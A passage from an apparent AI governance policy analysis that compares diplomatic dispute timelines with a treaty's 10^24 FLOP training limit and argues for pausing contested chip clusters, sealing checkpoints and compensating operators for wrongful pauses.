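| Procedure | Days | FLOP performed | Share of the 10^24 limit |
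| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI: acknowledgement | 1.5 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 10% |
| MIRI: acknowledgement and clarification | About 6 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 41% |
| World court's emergency order on Ukraine | 18 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 123% |
| Iran deal: dispute over access | 24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 164% |
| Iran deal: reversed veto, Security Council stage only | 30 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 205% |
| Iran, 2006: from referral to first sanctions | 322 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2,200% |

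MIRI's clarification arrives in time here only because the complaint came on the first day. If the suspicion arose on day ten, the site would cross the limit less than five days later. A site with 100,000 of the same chips would cross it in about seven hours, before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint. An agreement therefore needs a rule that stops the chips during a dispute, because faster diplomacy cannot solve this problem.

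Under Article VII of the November draft, if the technical body concludes that it cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, which is sensible because the operator has most of the evidence. A party that discovers an oversized run on its own territory must also halt it. But the veto that could cancel a pause order could apparently cancel the shutdown requirement too.

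The head of the inspectorate is probably the best person to order the first pause, because the inspectors have seen the evidence and, unlike the accuser, gain nothing from stopping a competitor. The order should take effect at once and stand until the council votes to lift it, and neither the accuser nor the accused should have a vote. A council of two would have to settle for a short pause that neither member could veto, and an arbitrator would then decide whether to extend it.

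A fixed end date protects the operator from an endless investigation, but it also lets a guilty operator withhold records until the time runs out. To prevent this, the countdown could pause whenever the inspectors were waiting for something the operator owed them. At the 2,000-chip site, once the operator handed over its code, the inspectors would have a set number of days to compare the code's power use with the meter readings. If the inspectors missed the deadline, the chips would restart.

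Pausing a training run does less damage than stopping most industrial processes. Training software regularly saves its progress, so the operator can resume from the last saved copy and lose perhaps a few hours of work. The inspectors would have to seal the saved copies as well as watch the power meters, or the operator could take a copy to another site and continue training there.

The main direct cost of a pause is idle equipment. MIRI put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 2,000 would cost about $62 million. If they last four years, each idle day wastes around $43,000, and a 24-day pause wastes about $1 million. With 100,000 chips, the same pause would waste about $51 million. A company racing its rivals could lose far more by releasing its model a month late.

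Contested tariffs are not paused while a trade dispute is heard. American steel tariffs took effect in March 2002, and foreign producers paid them until the United States withdrew them in December 2003, after losing at the World Trade Organization. Its rules gave the producers no compensation for those 20 months. Governments tolerate this because the losses are only financial. A finished AI model is much harder to take back, so the operator should be the first to bear the burden of waiting.

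If the inspectorate orders a pause over a suspicion that proves wrong, a fund that all parties pay into could cover the cost of the company's idle chips and staff. Making the accuser pay would discourage harassment, but it would also discourage a small country with an honest suspicion about a large one. The accuser could instead pay only if arbitrators found that it had invented or concealed evidence. No fund could easily give a company back its lead, though, so a rival might still think a false accusation worth making. The inspectorate should therefore refuse to order a pause on an accusation alone.
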